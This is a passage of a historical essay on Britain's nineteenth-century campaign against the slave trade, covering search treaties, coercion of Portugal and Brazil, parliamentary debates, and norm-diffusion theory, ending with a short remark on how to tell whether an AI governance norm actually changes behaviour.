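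A speaker in the House of Lords in 1843, quoted in Hansard, blamed the treaty's failure on a "trifling change" in the waters it covered. If the change was trifling, Britain could have accepted it. Geography was probably not the main obstacle for the Americans either. When Britain and France invited them to join the French conventions in the 1830s, they objected to a clause about searches off the American coast. Britain and France offered to remove it, and the United States still declined.

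By the late 1830s Britain and the United States both had real grievances. Sioussat concludes from the diplomatic correspondence that British cruisers delayed American ships on lawful voyages and sometimes seized them unjustly. Some of these ships came from New England, so the complaints weren't all from slaveholders. He also finds that Americans took part in the slave trade to Cuba and Brazil, and that foreign slavers raised the American flag to escape search.

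In March 1840, William Tucker of HMS *Wolverene* and John Paine of the USS *Grampus* agreed that each navy would hold any slaver it caught flying the other's flag and hand it to that country's nearest warship. The American government disavowed the agreement in 1841. Later that year, Britain ordered its captains to leave genuine American ships alone, "whether they shall have slaves on board or not". They could still board a ship if they suspected its American flag was false.

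### Lewis Cass in Paris

Britain called this boarding a right of visit and insisted that it was different from a right of search. General Lewis Cass, the American minister in Paris, denied this. In January 1842, while the French deputies were debating the five-power treaty, he published an anonymous pamphlet against it. He recalled impressment and warned that searches would hinder France's lawful trade with Africa. On 13 February he sent Guizot a formal protest without instructions from his government. He offered to resign if Washington didn't support him, but it approved the protest.

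Cass was right that the distinction was weak. In 1843 Edward Everett, the American minister in London, reported that Aberdeen had privately admitted there was no difference. But Cass's motives were probably mixed, since he was a strong opponent of Britain and sought the Democratic nomination for president soon after returning home.

Green's motives look more opportunistic. In December 1841 he told Everett that the right of search was no serious cause of difficulty between Britain and the United States. By 18 January he was predicting war unless Britain gave it up. He said American diplomatic correspondence had changed his mind, but he also expected that a war would end the abolition movement in the United States.

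It is hard to say how much the Americans influenced the vote in France. Deputies were already citing American resistance before Cass's pamphlet appeared, and his protest came after the Chamber adopted its amendment. Guizot argued for the treaty on the grounds that impressment gave the Americans a reason to refuse that France didn't have. But the historian and MP Thomas Macaulay believed there would have been no outcry in France if the United States had accepted searches. Either way, France's refusal helped American negotiators, because Britain could no longer claim a united Europe behind it.

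Green's theory about production costs had a smaller audience than Cass's arguments about the sea. Green later claimed that a leading French review had published an essay of his, but Sioussat searched the review's files and did not find it. In France, speakers mostly talked about freedom of navigation. A few French writers, notably Adolphe Jollivet, made Green's economic case, at a time when French planters in the Caribbean still owned slaves. On this evidence, Britain's naval past damaged its moral argument more than any suspicion that Britain was protecting its own planters.

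### The American flag from 1842 to 1862

Lord Ashburton, whom Britain sent to Washington to settle several disputes, gave up on searches. In the Webster-Ashburton Treaty, signed on 9 August 1842, the United States agreed to station its own squadron off the coast of Africa. The treaty gave British officers no right to search American ships and set up no mixed courts.

If Americans objected only to foreign officers boarding their ships, they could now police ships under their own flag themselves, and they did so in part. The US Navy sent 103 slave ships for trial between 1837 and 1862, most of them after the treaty. Prosecutors brought cases against more than a hundred people but won few convictions, and only one person was executed.

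For many years American law also failed to cover ships fitted out for slaving that had no captives aboard. A slaver could approach Africa under the American flag, which protected it from the British, and switch to another flag once captives were aboard. Congress could have closed this gap without giving Britain any power over American ships. It left the gap open for years, which suggests that national honour was not the only reason for refusing a stricter treaty.

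Britain and the United States also disagreed about what they had settled. Tyler implied to Congress that Britain had given up the right of visit, and Aberdeen indignantly denied it. Britain formally renounced the right in 1858. By then slavers were again shipping more enslaved people to Cuba, mostly in ships flying the American flag or no flag.

The American government finally accepted mutual search on 7 April 1862, in the Lyons–Seward Treaty. The treaty allowed searches in African and Cuban waters and covered ships equipped for slaving. It also created mixed courts in New York, Sierra Leone and Cape Town. The Senate, which had spoiled the treaty of 1824, approved this one unanimously within three weeks.

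Britain was still the leading naval power, and the constitution, which Monroe had thought incompatible with mixed courts, still had no provision permitting them. But the southern states had seceded, and President Abraham Lincoln wanted to keep Britain from helping them. Britain's renunciation of 1858 may have made the treaty easier to accept, since any search would now depend on American consent, but it had not led to a treaty in the three years before the war. Slavery at home had evidently been a large part of the obstacle, and the constitutional objection looks more like an excuse than the fear of impressment does.

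Southerners nonetheless sincerely believed that Britain was selfish. Confederate leaders had spent two decades denouncing Britain's moral claims as hollow, and Sioussat points out that they then counted on British self-interest to bring Britain to their side.

### How Britain tried to answer the suspicion

Britain responded to objections mainly by making searches reciprocal and confining them to agreed waters. These terms satisfied a friendly French government in the 1830s, but were no longer enough after the quarrel over Syria. The five-power treaty also made the terms somewhat less reassuring by extending the waters where searches were allowed. J. Randolph Clay, an American diplomat in Vienna, suspected that Britain wanted the larger zone to police shipping in the Far East.

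Joint courts, which had reassured Spain and Portugal, helped even less because France and Monroe both rejected them. Prompt compensation for wrongful seizures might have helped more. After a British cruiser boarded the *Tigris*, a New England ship, in October 1840, Aberdeen promised in 1842 to compensate the owners, but they did not receive the money until 1854.

British politicians sometimes strengthened the suspicion. In 1845 Palmerston called it "palpably absurd" to think that searches could serve any British interest beyond ending the slave trade. Five years later he recommended suppressing the trade to the Commons as a way to gain African markets and cotton. The two statements are compatible, but an economic argument that might win votes in London would have confirmed the suspicions of Green's readers.

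Britain got more cooperation by dropping its demand for searches. France kept its ships stationed off the African coast, and the United States at least began to patrol there. *The Possibilities and Limits of International Cooperation*, a chapter published in 2021, also finds a growing international consensus against slavery from the mid-1840s, when France was withdrawing from mutual search.

The concession came too late to prevent wider damage. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the dispute helped keep Britain and France from repairing their alliance after the Syrian crisis. Britain turned instead to Russia, its most serious rival. They think this encouraged Tsar Nicholas I to act more boldly against the Ottoman Empire, and so contributed to the Crimean War, in which Britain fought Russia.

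## Coercion, cost and what ended the slave trade

Britain compromised with France and the United States over searches, but it used force against Portugal and Brazil. Both were much weaker than Britain and had promised by treaty to give up at least part of the slave trade. In 1839 and 1845 Parliament passed Acts that let the navy seize their slave ships and British courts condemn them, with or without the two governments' consent.

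### The Act of 1839 against Portuguese ships

Palmerston first acted without Parliament, authorising the navy to seize any ship under the Portuguese flag that carried captives or slaving equipment. As *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) recounts, he soon realised that shipowners could sue the officers responsible, because no treaty allowed seizures on these terms. His bill of 1839 protected the officers from these suits. It also extended their bounties to captures south of the equator and sent the captured ships to British vice admiralty courts instead of the mixed commissions.

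Tory peers at first defeated the bill in the House of Lords. The Duke of Wellington relied on the judgment in *Le Louis* and argued that only the government, not Parliament, could order what amounted to acts of war. He also warned that other maritime nations might respond with "universal war". The bill eventually passed, and no such war followed. Three years later Portugal signed the stricter treaty it had resisted throughout the 1830s. The Act probably helped to bring about this agreement, which granted Britain powers it had already begun to take by force.

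In 1840 the British naval officer Joseph Denman blockaded Gallinas, a slaving centre in West Africa. He captured 15 vessels, freed 800 people and destroyed eight barracoons, the pens where traders held captives before loading them onto ships. From mid-1839 to mid-1842 British squadrons inflicted heavy losses on slavers, and the Brazilian trade fell sharply.

The government's lawyers then withdrew their support for Denman's methods in May 1842. One of the slave traders at Gallinas sued him for damage to property. The case deterred other officers from copying him until 1848, when, according to Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, the court found in his favour. By July 1844 officers also had orders not to make captures in Brazilian or West African waters without the local authorities' consent.

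The slave trade recovered as the navy held back, which suggests that Denman's methods had worked. But William Hutt, a free-trade MP who wanted to end the naval campaign, attributed the earlier fall to a commercial depression and to officials in Cuba and Brazil who had honestly tried to stop imports. Hansard's *House Of Commons* records his account of 19 March 1850, in which exports from Africa fell to about 30,000 people in 1842, then rose to 55,000 in 1843 and 84,000 in 1847. The officials left their posts in 1843, as commerce was reviving. So much changed in about a year that the figures can't show how much of the fall was due to the navy.

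### The Act of 1845 against Brazilian ships

Aberdeen disliked Palmerston's methods, and told the Admiralty that even an eminent good should not be achieved "otherwise than by lawful means". But in 1845 Britain's right to search Brazilian ships expired. That right came from its 1817 treaty with Portugal, which Brazil had taken over at independence. Without a replacement, the navy would have had to leave the largest remaining branch of the slave trade alone.

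Aberdeen turned instead to an 1826 treaty, which Britain had obtained in return for recognising Brazil's independence. The treaty provided that slave trading by Brazilians would be "deemed and treated as piracy". Any navy could seize pirates, so Aberdeen concluded that Britain could seize Brazilian slavers and try the ships in its own courts. He was confident that the government's lawyers would give "such an opinion as we desire".

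The Commons was less sure, because Brazil's legislature had never made slave trading piracy and its government could not create a crime by signing a treaty. Peel replied that the treaty was enough. After Parliament passed the Act, the lawyers themselves indicated that they were not confident it was valid.

The two Acts left the mixed commissions at Freetown with almost nothing to do. They heard no new cases in 1848, while the British vice admiralty court there decided 31. Fourteen of those ships had sailed under the Brazilian flag and 15 had no flag or papers. These figures come from a British judge's dispatch that Palmerston read to a Commons committee, printed in the House of Commons' *First Report from the Select Committee on the Slave Trade* (1849). The judge thought that slavers preferred the British court. Each year Britain published the names of everyone involved in mixed-commission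 cases, but a slaver who destroyed his papers before capture went before the vice admiralty court, where he lost his ship without having his name published.

The slave trade kept growing despite the capture of slave ships on the high seas, especially after Britain admitted slave-grown sugar in 1846. By the end of the decade, many MPs had concluded that the effort to suppress it was futile.

### The inquiries of 1848 and 1849

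Hutt chaired two select committees on the slave trade. The first found that British cruisers had freed little more than 4% of the people shipped from Africa in 1846 and 1847, although the squadron had never been stronger. It put the direct cost of suppression at £650,000 a year or more. The committee believed that the size of the trade depended mainly on European demand for the products of slave labour, and that Britain's purchases of slave-grown sugar had made the trade harder to curb.

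The second committee adopted these findings in the House of Commons' *Second Report from the Select Committee on the Slave Trade* (1849), which concluded that a naval force could not suppress the trade. The committee considered harsher measures, such as destroying barracoons, punishing crews as pirates and forcing Brazil and Spain to free every illegally imported slave. It rejected them because it expected other nations to object and Britain to abandon such a policy almost as soon as it began.

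Hutt carried this report only by his casting vote, and the evidence was less one-sided than the conclusion. Of the 14 naval officers his committees examined, those who had served recently were the most pessimistic. Captain Mansell, who left the African coast in 1848, thought no naval force could stop the trade while demand in America stayed high. If the navy closed one stretch of coast, slavers would load somewhere else. Sir Charles Hotham, the squadron's last commander, also doubted force would succeed, but he thought withdrawing the squadron with nothing in its place would damage Britain's honour.

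One of Hutt's stronger arguments was that the price of slaves in Brazil had been falling for six or seven years, when it should have risen if the navy was keeping captives out. Another witness reported 8,000 unsold slaves in the Brazilian market. Prices had risen over the longer period of suppression, but the recent fall suggests that traders had learned to evade even a large squadron.

Critics also said the squadron made the voyage deadlier, because slavers packed people into small, fast ships to escape capture. In the committee's tables, 14% of captives died at sea before 1815 and 25% afterwards. The 25% figure is the same for every period up to 1840, so it looks more like an assumption than a measurement. Hotham and Commander Matson denied that ending the patrols would improve conditions. Matson recalled that captives had suffered as much when the trade was legal.

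Palmerston told the committee that suppression was going better than he had believed a year earlier. But in the dispatch he read out in support, the judge at Freetown doubted that any squadron could finish the task without honest help from the governments of Brazil and Spain.

### The vote of 19 March 1850

Hutt moved that Britain seek release from the treaties requiring it to keep a squadron off Africa. The most important was the 1845 agreement with France, and France had itself asked to reduce its squadron to 12 ships. Hutt said that suppressing the slave trade took up a quarter of the British warships then at sea and had cost £25 million in thirty years.

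He also read out a letter that Lord John Russell, by then prime minister, had written as a minister in 1839. In it, Russell doubted that patrols could stop the trade even "if the whole British Navy could be employed". He was arguing for an expedition to the river Niger, part of a plan to replace slaving with farming and lawful trade. Fever struck the crews and the model farm failed, which left the government relying on the navy.

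William Gladstone, a future prime minister who had sat on the 1849 committee, listed what success would require. Britain would have to

- repeal the Sugar Duties Act of 1846,
- at least double the squadron,
- obtain a right of search from France and the United States,
- punish slavers as pirates, and
- compel Spain and Brazil to keep their treaties.

He thought Britain could do the first two but that other nations would never permit the rest. Under the treaties, Britain could demand the freedom of every slave imported into Brazil since 1830, but he thought it "would not dare" to go to war for this.

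Gladstone also objected to ministers mixing their reasons. The President of the Board of Trade had spent about half of his speech appealing to humanity and the other half describing the harm that withdrawal would do to the West Indian colonies. Gladstone said foreigners who heard this would conclude that Britain's real motive was its colonial interest and that the appeal to humanity was for show. He asked MPs to imagine that a more advanced nation had tried to force abolition on Britain sixty years earlier. He argued that English opinion would have turned against that nation, and he thought British pressure was now having the same effect in Brazil.

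Russell answered that withdrawal would save only about half the money, since Hotham thought protecting British commerce and lives would still take ten or twelve of the 26 ships off West Africa. He predicted a rush of slaves into Brazil and more sugar than the West Indies could compete with. He ended by saying that if Britain gave up "this high and holy work", it could no longer expect God's blessings.

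The Commons rejected the motion by 232 votes to 154. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* breaks down the vote by party. The Peelites were Conservatives who had followed Peel in supporting free trade, while the Protectionists had broken with him over it.

| Party | For withdrawal | Against withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals and Whigs | 48 | 176 |
| Peelites | 17 | 23 |
| Protectionists | 89 | 33 |
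| Total | 154 | 232 |

Hutt's side had doubled its support since 1848. It would have won more votes if Russell and Palmerston had not threatened to resign, so some of the 176 Liberals and Whigs were probably voting to keep their government in office.

### British warships in Brazilian harbours

Palmerston had already begun to move the campaign from Africa to Brazil. In 1849 warships that had been blockading Buenos Aires became available, and a well-placed informant in Brazil supplied regular intelligence about slavers. By June 1850 British ships were entering Brazilian ports and sending parties ashore. At Paranaguá, in the south, a British warship exchanged fire with a Brazilian fort.

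On 8 July most members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies supported strong resistance to Britain. Three days later the Emperor met his Council of State, which opposed it. The Council thought a long conflict would paralyse Brazil's commerce, cut its public revenue and leave it exposed in the war it expected with Argentina, and might encourage slaves to revolt. The foreign minister, Paulino, then told the deputies that the rest of the civilised world opposed the slave trade, and asked them, "Can we resist the torrent?"

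Brazil's government passed its new law that September and enforced it. Slave imports fell heavily by the end of the year and had almost stopped by 1853. Gladstone had been wrong about what Britain would dare to do, and the committee had been wrong to expect harsher measures to collapse at once. Palmerston may still have been lucky. The fighting at Paranaguá alarmed British naval officers, and *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* describes Britain's position afterwards as partly a bluff. If Brazil had held out for another year, legal doubts and opposition in the Commons could have forced Palmerston to stop.

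### Why Brazil gave way

Brazil first outlawed the slave trade in 1831, after British pressure, but imports of enslaved people then boomed. A full explanation of how the trade ended has to cover why that law failed and a later one succeeded. Some modern writers instead give Britain's navy all the credit. The historian Niall Ferguson wrote in *Empire* (2002) that to end the Brazilian trade the British "simply sent a gunboat".

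In 1970 Leslie Bethell argued that British pressure had ended Brazil's slave trade. He was careful to say only that naval action had at least "greatly accelerated" Brazil's own efforts, even if it was not their only cause. Later historians looked for causes inside Brazil, such as slaveholders' fear of insurrection and an outbreak of yellow fever. Needell (2001), in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*, reviewed the evidence on slavery, the African trade and the epidemic, and questioned these explanations. He agreed with Bethell that British pressure was central, but gave more weight to Brazil's political leaders and to the relationship between state and society.

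The order of events supports Bethell and Needell. Brazil's leaders had lived with the danger of revolt for decades, but they reversed their policy within days of a military crisis. Fear of revolt also played a part, since the Council of State mentioned it, but the council discussed revolt as something a war with Britain would set off. The fear therefore made British pressure more effective.

Brazil also had a government that could carry out its decision. In the 1830s a transfer of power to the provinces had led to years of violence. By the late 1840s the central government was much stronger, and the Conservatives who ran it had close ties to the planters and merchants they needed to persuade. Needell writes that the Conservatives "chose their state over their long-term access to slave labour". He thinks a Liberal government in 1850 would probably have protested, failed to enforce a ban and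 drifted into armed conflict.

Their choice was easier because planters could still buy slaves within Brazil. Many planters also owed money to the slave traders, who were mostly Portuguese and increasingly unpopular. Hutt's evidence of unsold captives and falling prices also suggests that the choice was easier, since a planter who had just bought enough slaves could accept the end of imports more readily than one who was short of workers. Hutt himself used this evidence to argue that the squadron was useless.

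Events in Lagos, on the West African coast, show more clearly why a capable government mattered. In 1851 Britain intervened to install a ruler who would cooperate against the slave trade. He could not or would not do enough, so Britain intervened again in 1853. In 1861 it annexed the territory, a step British governments had generally tried to avoid. The navy had been able to withdraw from Brazil because the Brazilian government was prepared to enforce the ban.

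### Cuba, Spain and the American flag

After 1850 Cuba was the only large market left. On paper, Spain had accepted most of what Britain asked for, and in March 1845 it passed a penal law against slave traders. The judge at Freetown wrote that the law had struck Spanish traders "with terror", noting that only one ship under the Spanish flag had come before the mixed courts there in two years. He also suspected that some of the slavers sailing as Brazilians were really Spanish. The law made slavers less willing to use the Spanish flag, but it did not necessarily stop Spaniards from trading.

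Slave imports to Cuba depended heavily on who governed the island. Hutt credited General Valdez, who governed until 1843, with a serious attempt to keep captives out. Gladstone used Cuba to question whether the navy's patrols had reduced the trade. British cruisers caught slavers off Africa regardless of their destination, so he asked why patrols should have reduced imports to Cuba while imports to Brazil rose. A change in Cuban policy or demand would explain the difference more easily than the patrols could.

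The Cuban slave trade shrank in the 1840s, whatever the cause, but the decline did not last. Britain never attacked slavers at Havana as it had in Brazil's ports. Doing so would have meant fighting Spain, a European power, close to the United States, which was already hostile to British searches. The American flag protected slavers until the treaty of 1862, and the Cuban trade ended within five years.

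That treaty resulted more from the American Civil War than from British pressure, so British pressure explains the end of the Cuban trade less well than it explains Brazil's decision in 1850. Brazil responded to Britain's threat within days.

### What Gwee and Tan found

In *The long campaign* (*Explorations in Economic History*, 2025), the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan assembled new archival data on the navy's patrols to trace how the campaign grew and how far it reduced the trade. They compared the effect of enforcement at sea with that of changes in demand, and analysed parliamentary votes on ending the patrols to explain why Britain persisted.

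According to Marginal Revolution's summary of their results, *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the patrols took up more than 14% of the entire fleet at their peak in the late 1840s and early 1850s. Hutt's figure of a quarter was higher partly because he counted only ships at sea and left out mail packets and survey vessels. Over the campaign, the navy captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, nearly twice as many as passed through the mixed commissions.

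Even so, Gwee and Tan find that the patrols reduced the trade only modestly at best. The trade fell much further when Brazil enforced its 1850 law. By mid-century, nearly 80% of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags, so closing that one market reduced the trade more than decades of patrols off Africa had. The committees of the 1840s had made a similar point about demand.

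Brazil's law counts as a change in demand, but British warships helped to cause it, and Gwee and Tan credit the Act of 1845 with adding to the pressure. The result therefore does not apply to British coercion in general. The evidence suggests that coercion worked better when it changed a government's policy than when it caught ships one at a time.

Gwee and Tan find that ideology was the dominant factor in votes supporting the patrols. Marginal Revolution, whose author usually looks for material interests behind political decisions, accepts this finding and describes the campaign as mainly a matter of moral principle. Some caution is needed because the threatened resignations of 1850 gave even Liberals who cared little about the slave trade a motive to vote against Hutt.

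Some opponents of slavery also opposed the naval campaign. The British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society, which had many Quaker members and leaned towards pacifism, wanted to attack slavery itself instead. In the 1850 debate, one of Hutt's supporters wanted Britain to stop attempting "the moral government of the world". Ideology can therefore explain votes on both sides, and the majority thought Britain was entitled to use force for a moral end.

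### Whether competition alone would have kept the squadron at sea

A government that cared only about protecting British producers from Cuba and Brazil would have had some reason to try enforcement. By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, the campaign's direct cost was about a fifteenth of the most Britain could have recovered by ending foreign slave trading, so even a modest chance of success might have justified the attempt.

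Continuing the campaign would have been much harder to justify. By 1850 it had lasted three decades, the slave trade was larger than when Denman attacked Gallinas, and two committees had called the method hopeless. Most of the planters' allies in Parliament were ready to stop and preferred a tariff, which Parliament could impose without the consent of Brazil or Spain.

The West Indian MPs' position is less clear. Hutt told the House he did not expect their votes, so he evidently believed they wanted the squadron to stay. But he also counted one of them, Barkly, in the 1848 majority that had found naval suppression a failure. Those who wanted enforcement were far too few to save it.

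British leaders kept the campaign going partly out of moral conviction and partly because they feared losing prestige if they gave up. The Foreign Office's Slave Trade Department, which had existed since 1821, also helped sustain it by giving abolitionists regular access to the government and officials a continuing stake in the work. None of these influences depended on competition from foreign planters.

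A government motivated only by competition might well have ordered the attack on Brazil's harbours, because it was quick and used ships already in the region. It is unlikely to have funded the years of failed efforts that came first, or to have waited until Brazil was able to comply. It would also have had little reason to expose its colonial planters to competition from Brazilian sugar. Russell's government did so in 1846, four years before it risked a war to stop Brazil importing slaves.

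## How a national ban becomes an international norm

By the early 1840s more than twenty nations, including, Martinez notes, all the Atlantic maritime powers, had promised by treaty to abolish the slave trade. Yet by Kaufmann and Pape's count, slavers shipped an average of about 525,000 captives per decade from 1811 to 1850. The last link of the five-link claim is that other states comply and the limit becomes normal. In this case governments publicly accepted the limit long before their subjects stopped trading in slaves.

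### The norm life cycle

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. It divides the spread of a norm between states into three stages, which differ in who acts, why, and how.

| Stage | Who acts | Motive | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs (people who campaign for a new standard) and the organisations they work through | Empathy, altruism, belief in the cause | Persuasion |
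| Cascade | Governments that already accept the norm, international organisations, campaign networks | Governments that follow want legitimacy, acceptance by other states and esteem | Praise and criticism, backed by material sanctions and incentives |
| Internalization | Officials and professions such as law and medicine | Conformity, as people stop considering alternatives | Training and habit |

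The first Geneva Convention began with one such entrepreneur, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant. His experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 transformed him, and he helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders, who were used to treating captured medical staff as spoils of war, that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

A norm cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Campaigners for women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 to 1930, to persuade twenty states, then roughly a third of the total. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Until 1930 no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but some later adopters faced no such pressure. The ban on land mines spread much faster. About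 sixty states supported it by May 1997, and 124 had accepted the treaty by that December.

Which states join also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm would fail in its purpose without that state. France and Britain produced land mines, so their support in mid-1997 counted for more than support from a country without mines. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. But a cascade doesn't need every critical state. Most countries joined the land mine treaty even though the United States refused to sign it.

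### Where a selfish enforcer fits

Finnemore and Sikkink's account gives self-interested enforcers little role while a norm is emerging. A norm entrepreneur has to convince people that something they regard as natural is wrong, and people who suspect a commercial motive have a reason to doubt the argument. Motives matter less once a cascade has begun, because a government that fears sanctions will respond to them whatever the motive behind them. Finnemore and Sikkink also point out that obeying a norm can often be in a state's own interest. We would therefore expect moral campaigners to come first and self-interested enforcers to join later. The British planters fit this sequence, since they turned against foreign slavers only after abolitionists had won the ban at home.

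In *Global prohibition regimes*, Nadelmann (1990) studies activities that states forbid both in international law and in their own criminal law, such as piracy, slavery, drug trafficking and aircraft hijacking. He argues that governments create these international prohibitions partly out of self-interest, because they cannot stop a cross-border activity alone or with only one partner. Leakage causes the same problem for a state with its own ban. Moral and emotional motives also play a part, including conscience, humanitarian feeling, fear, prejudice and the urge to convert others.

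The reading notes in *Nadelman* (2008) quote his description of how most such regimes develop:

1. Most societies accept the activity under certain conditions, and states often take part in it.
2. Legal scholars, religious groups and other campaigners redefine it as an evil, and governments gradually withdraw from it.
3. Campaigners press all states to make it a crime and to sign international conventions.
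4. If they succeed, police act against it in much of the world, with international institutions coordinating the work.
5. In some cases, the activity survives only on a small scale and in obscure places.

The resulting norms usually mirror the criminal laws of the states that have dominated the world. Coercion by a powerful state fits easily into Nadelmann's account. In a review of *Policing the Globe*, which Nadelmann later wrote with the political scientist Peter Andreas, Zagaris (2007) highlights the book's treatment of moral campaigns and of "coercive co-optation and hegemonic leadership" by the United States and Western Europe. But reaching the fifth stage also depends on how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement, so a self-interested state could get other countries to pass the laws it wanted and still lose business to foreigners.

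Laws against human trafficking spread in a similar way. *The Global Diffusion of Law* (2018) finds that they spread largely because their supporters presented trafficking more as organised crime than as an abuse of human rights. This evidently appealed to governments' self-interest, since it gave them a way to confront cross-border movements they saw as threatening. Road networks also help to explain where the laws spread. But McDonald, in *The Global Prohibition Regime Against Trafficking in Persons*, describes the laws' results as limited.

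### British treaties and the ranking of states

Keene (2007), in *A Case Study of the Construction of International Hierarchy*, asks why Britain made different kinds of treaties against the slave trade with different partners, including European maritime powers, the new American republics, Muslim rulers in northern and eastern Africa, and chiefs on the West African coast. The strength of each partner explains some of the variation, but Keene gives more weight to a legal doctrine that emerged in the late eighteenth century. It emphasised treaties as a source of international law and separated a "family of civilized nations" from "barbarous peoples". If Keene is right, how a state enforces a limit abroad depends more on where it ranks the other state than on why it wants the limit enforced.

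McGregor (2019), in *Lord Palmerston and British Anti-Slavery, 1830-1865*, finds that Palmerston, the minister behind much of the coercion, ranked countries in a similar way. He cajoled, pushed or forced them partly according to their place on his imagined "scale of civilisation". McGregor attributes his lifelong commitment to anti-slavery to a sense of moral duty, sincere humanitarian feeling and a desire to advance British interests, and thinks public opinion had only a limited effect on him. This qualifies Kaufmann and Pape's explanation that politicians adopted the abolitionists' programme to stay in power. Other ministers may have needed that incentive more than Palmerston did.

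A government concerned only with competition would have wanted to stop both Cuba and Brazil from importing slaves, but Britain attacked slavers in Brazil's harbours and not at Havana. Cuba belonged to Spain, whose rank as an old European monarchy could help to explain the difference, but so could the greater military risk. Portugal is a better test because it was as European as Spain but weaker. Parliament authorised the seizure of Portuguese ships in 1839, so weakness evidently mattered more than rank in that decision.

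Keene's argument is stronger on the form of the treaties. Portugal was weak, but its treaty still gave it judges on the mixed commissions, while Britain set up no such courts with West African chiefs. The planters' interests are also a poor explanation for the breadth of the treaty network. Treaties with other maritime states could stop slavers from sailing under their flags, but an agreement with a Muslim ruler in North Africa did little to help a sugar planter in Jamaica.

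### Treaty signatures and the size of the slave trade

The table lists states' commitments alongside the number of captives, using figures from Martinez and from Kaufmann and Pape. The figures for the first two periods count captives who arrived, while the third counts everyone shipped, including those who died at sea. So only large differences are meaningful.

| Period | Commitments | Captives |
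|---|---|---|
| 1790s | Denmark decrees a ban in 1792 | 771,000 |
| First decade of the 1800s | Britain and the United States ban their own trade | 609,000 |
| 1811–1850 | More than twenty nations sign treaties by the early 1840s | 525,000 per decade on average |
| Late 1860s | The last importing states enforce their bans | A few hundred a year |

British ships carried 52% of all captives between 1791 and 1805. If nobody had replaced them, the slave trade would have roughly halved. It fell by only about a third between the 1790s and the average for 1811–1850, so foreign slavers took over much of what Britain gave up. The decline was also uneven. In the late 1840s, when most of the treaties were already in place, exports of captives from West Africa were back to about their 1790s rate.

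By Finnemore and Sikkink's measure, the norm should already have reached its tipping point. Twenty states made up about a third of the total in 1930 and would have been a larger share in the 1840s, when there were fewer recognised states. The signatories also included Spain, Portugal and Brazil, which were critical states because their ships and plantations sustained most of the remaining trade.

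Finnemore and Sikkink could answer that a norm can exist before it changes behaviour, so they look for evidence of it in how governments justify themselves. When the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it implicitly recognised the norm against them. Brazil's foreign minister did the same in 1850, when he appealed to the opinion of the civilised world instead of defending the slave trade. Brazil gave way when it did because of British warships, but the norm gave it a respectable reason for doing so.

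Kaufmann and Pape find that attempts to persuade people in other countries played almost no role in ending the slave trade. They attribute the end of about 80% of the trade to direct British efforts and the rest to independent French and American decisions to stop importing slaves. The 80% figure overstates Britain's effect because it includes Cuba, where the American Civil War mattered more than British pressure. Even so, little of the decline seems to have come from governments seeking one another's esteem.

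Martinez gives law a larger role and concludes that neither coercion nor law would have been enough alone. She thinks the slave trade ended when attitudes changed in various countries and their governments enforced their own bans, and that the international campaign contributed to those changes. *Possibilities and Limits of International Cooperation* describes the treaties as a regime founded on the idea of enforcing a humanitarian norm, by military means if necessary. Force therefore helped spread the norm from early on, whereas in Finnemore and Sikkink's account material pressure mainly supports the socialisation of states during the cascade.

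Women's suffrage spread without such force. The first countries to adopt it were New Zealand, Australia and Finland, none of them a great power. A country that gave women the vote lost nothing if its neighbours did not, whereas a country that left the slave trade lost business to those that stayed in it. Denmark ended its slave trade in 1803 and Haiti declared slavery abolished in 1804, both before the British ban (Brito, 2023, *Seeking Capture, Resisting Seizure*), but neither could make larger countries follow.

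### Objections to the life cycle

The slave trade did not pass through the stages in order. Britain was seizing foreign slavers by 1808, before most states had accepted the norm, and Brazil imported more people after outlawing the trade in 1831. Finnemore and Sikkink do not claim that every norm completes the cycle, and they allow international rules to come before or after a cascade begins. On this reading, certain motives and mechanisms matter most at each stage, but others can still operate. This is a fair defence, but it makes the model harder to use for prediction. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars had not explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will.

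Finnemore and Sikkink's evidence also comes mostly from norms that succeeded. To learn whether reaching a third of states makes a cascade likely, we would need to know how many norms reached that point and then stalled. They discuss a failure, the temperance campaign against alcohol, which shared many organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. But temperance never reached a tipping point, so it doesn't show how often norms stall after reaching one.

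They attribute its failure to its content, citing research that found norms spread more easily when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially if the cause of the harm is obvious. The political scientist Richard Price doubts that content is decisive. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, yet only they have attracted such a prohibition. Kaufmann and Pape raise a different selection problem, which is that most research on moral norms has examined causes that demanded little sacrifice from states, and the same explanations may not hold for causes that demand more.

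Brito objects to histories that adopt the British position and portray other countries as merely obstructing Britain or resisting its abuses. Treaty partners also influenced what the rules meant in practice. For example, Brazilian judges resisted Britain's reading of how the two countries' treaty applied to empty slave ships. Finnemore and Sikkink write that new norms enter a "highly contested normative space", but they associate this mainly with a norm's emergence, whereas Britain and Brazil were disputing a rule that both had already signed.

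A norm can also weaken after states have accepted it, as when France restored its slave trade in 1802. Martinez observed in 2008 that no government officially defended slavery any longer, but that powerful countries were defending torture, which international law forbids just as strictly. Judging whether a norm still holds therefore has to take account of what states do as well as what they say. A supporter of the norm life cycle could reply that a government which defends its conduct still recognises the norm, but if every excuse counts as evidence that a norm still holds, no amount of violation could show that it doesn't.

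### How to recognise a real AI norm

Governments could keep a promise about AI without changing anything they do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg, *International Law and International Relations*, 2007) argue that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. Every state would comply with a ban on superintelligence for as long as nobody could build it. Better evidence that a limit changes behavior would be a developer cancelling a training run because of it, despite being able and wanting to go ahead.

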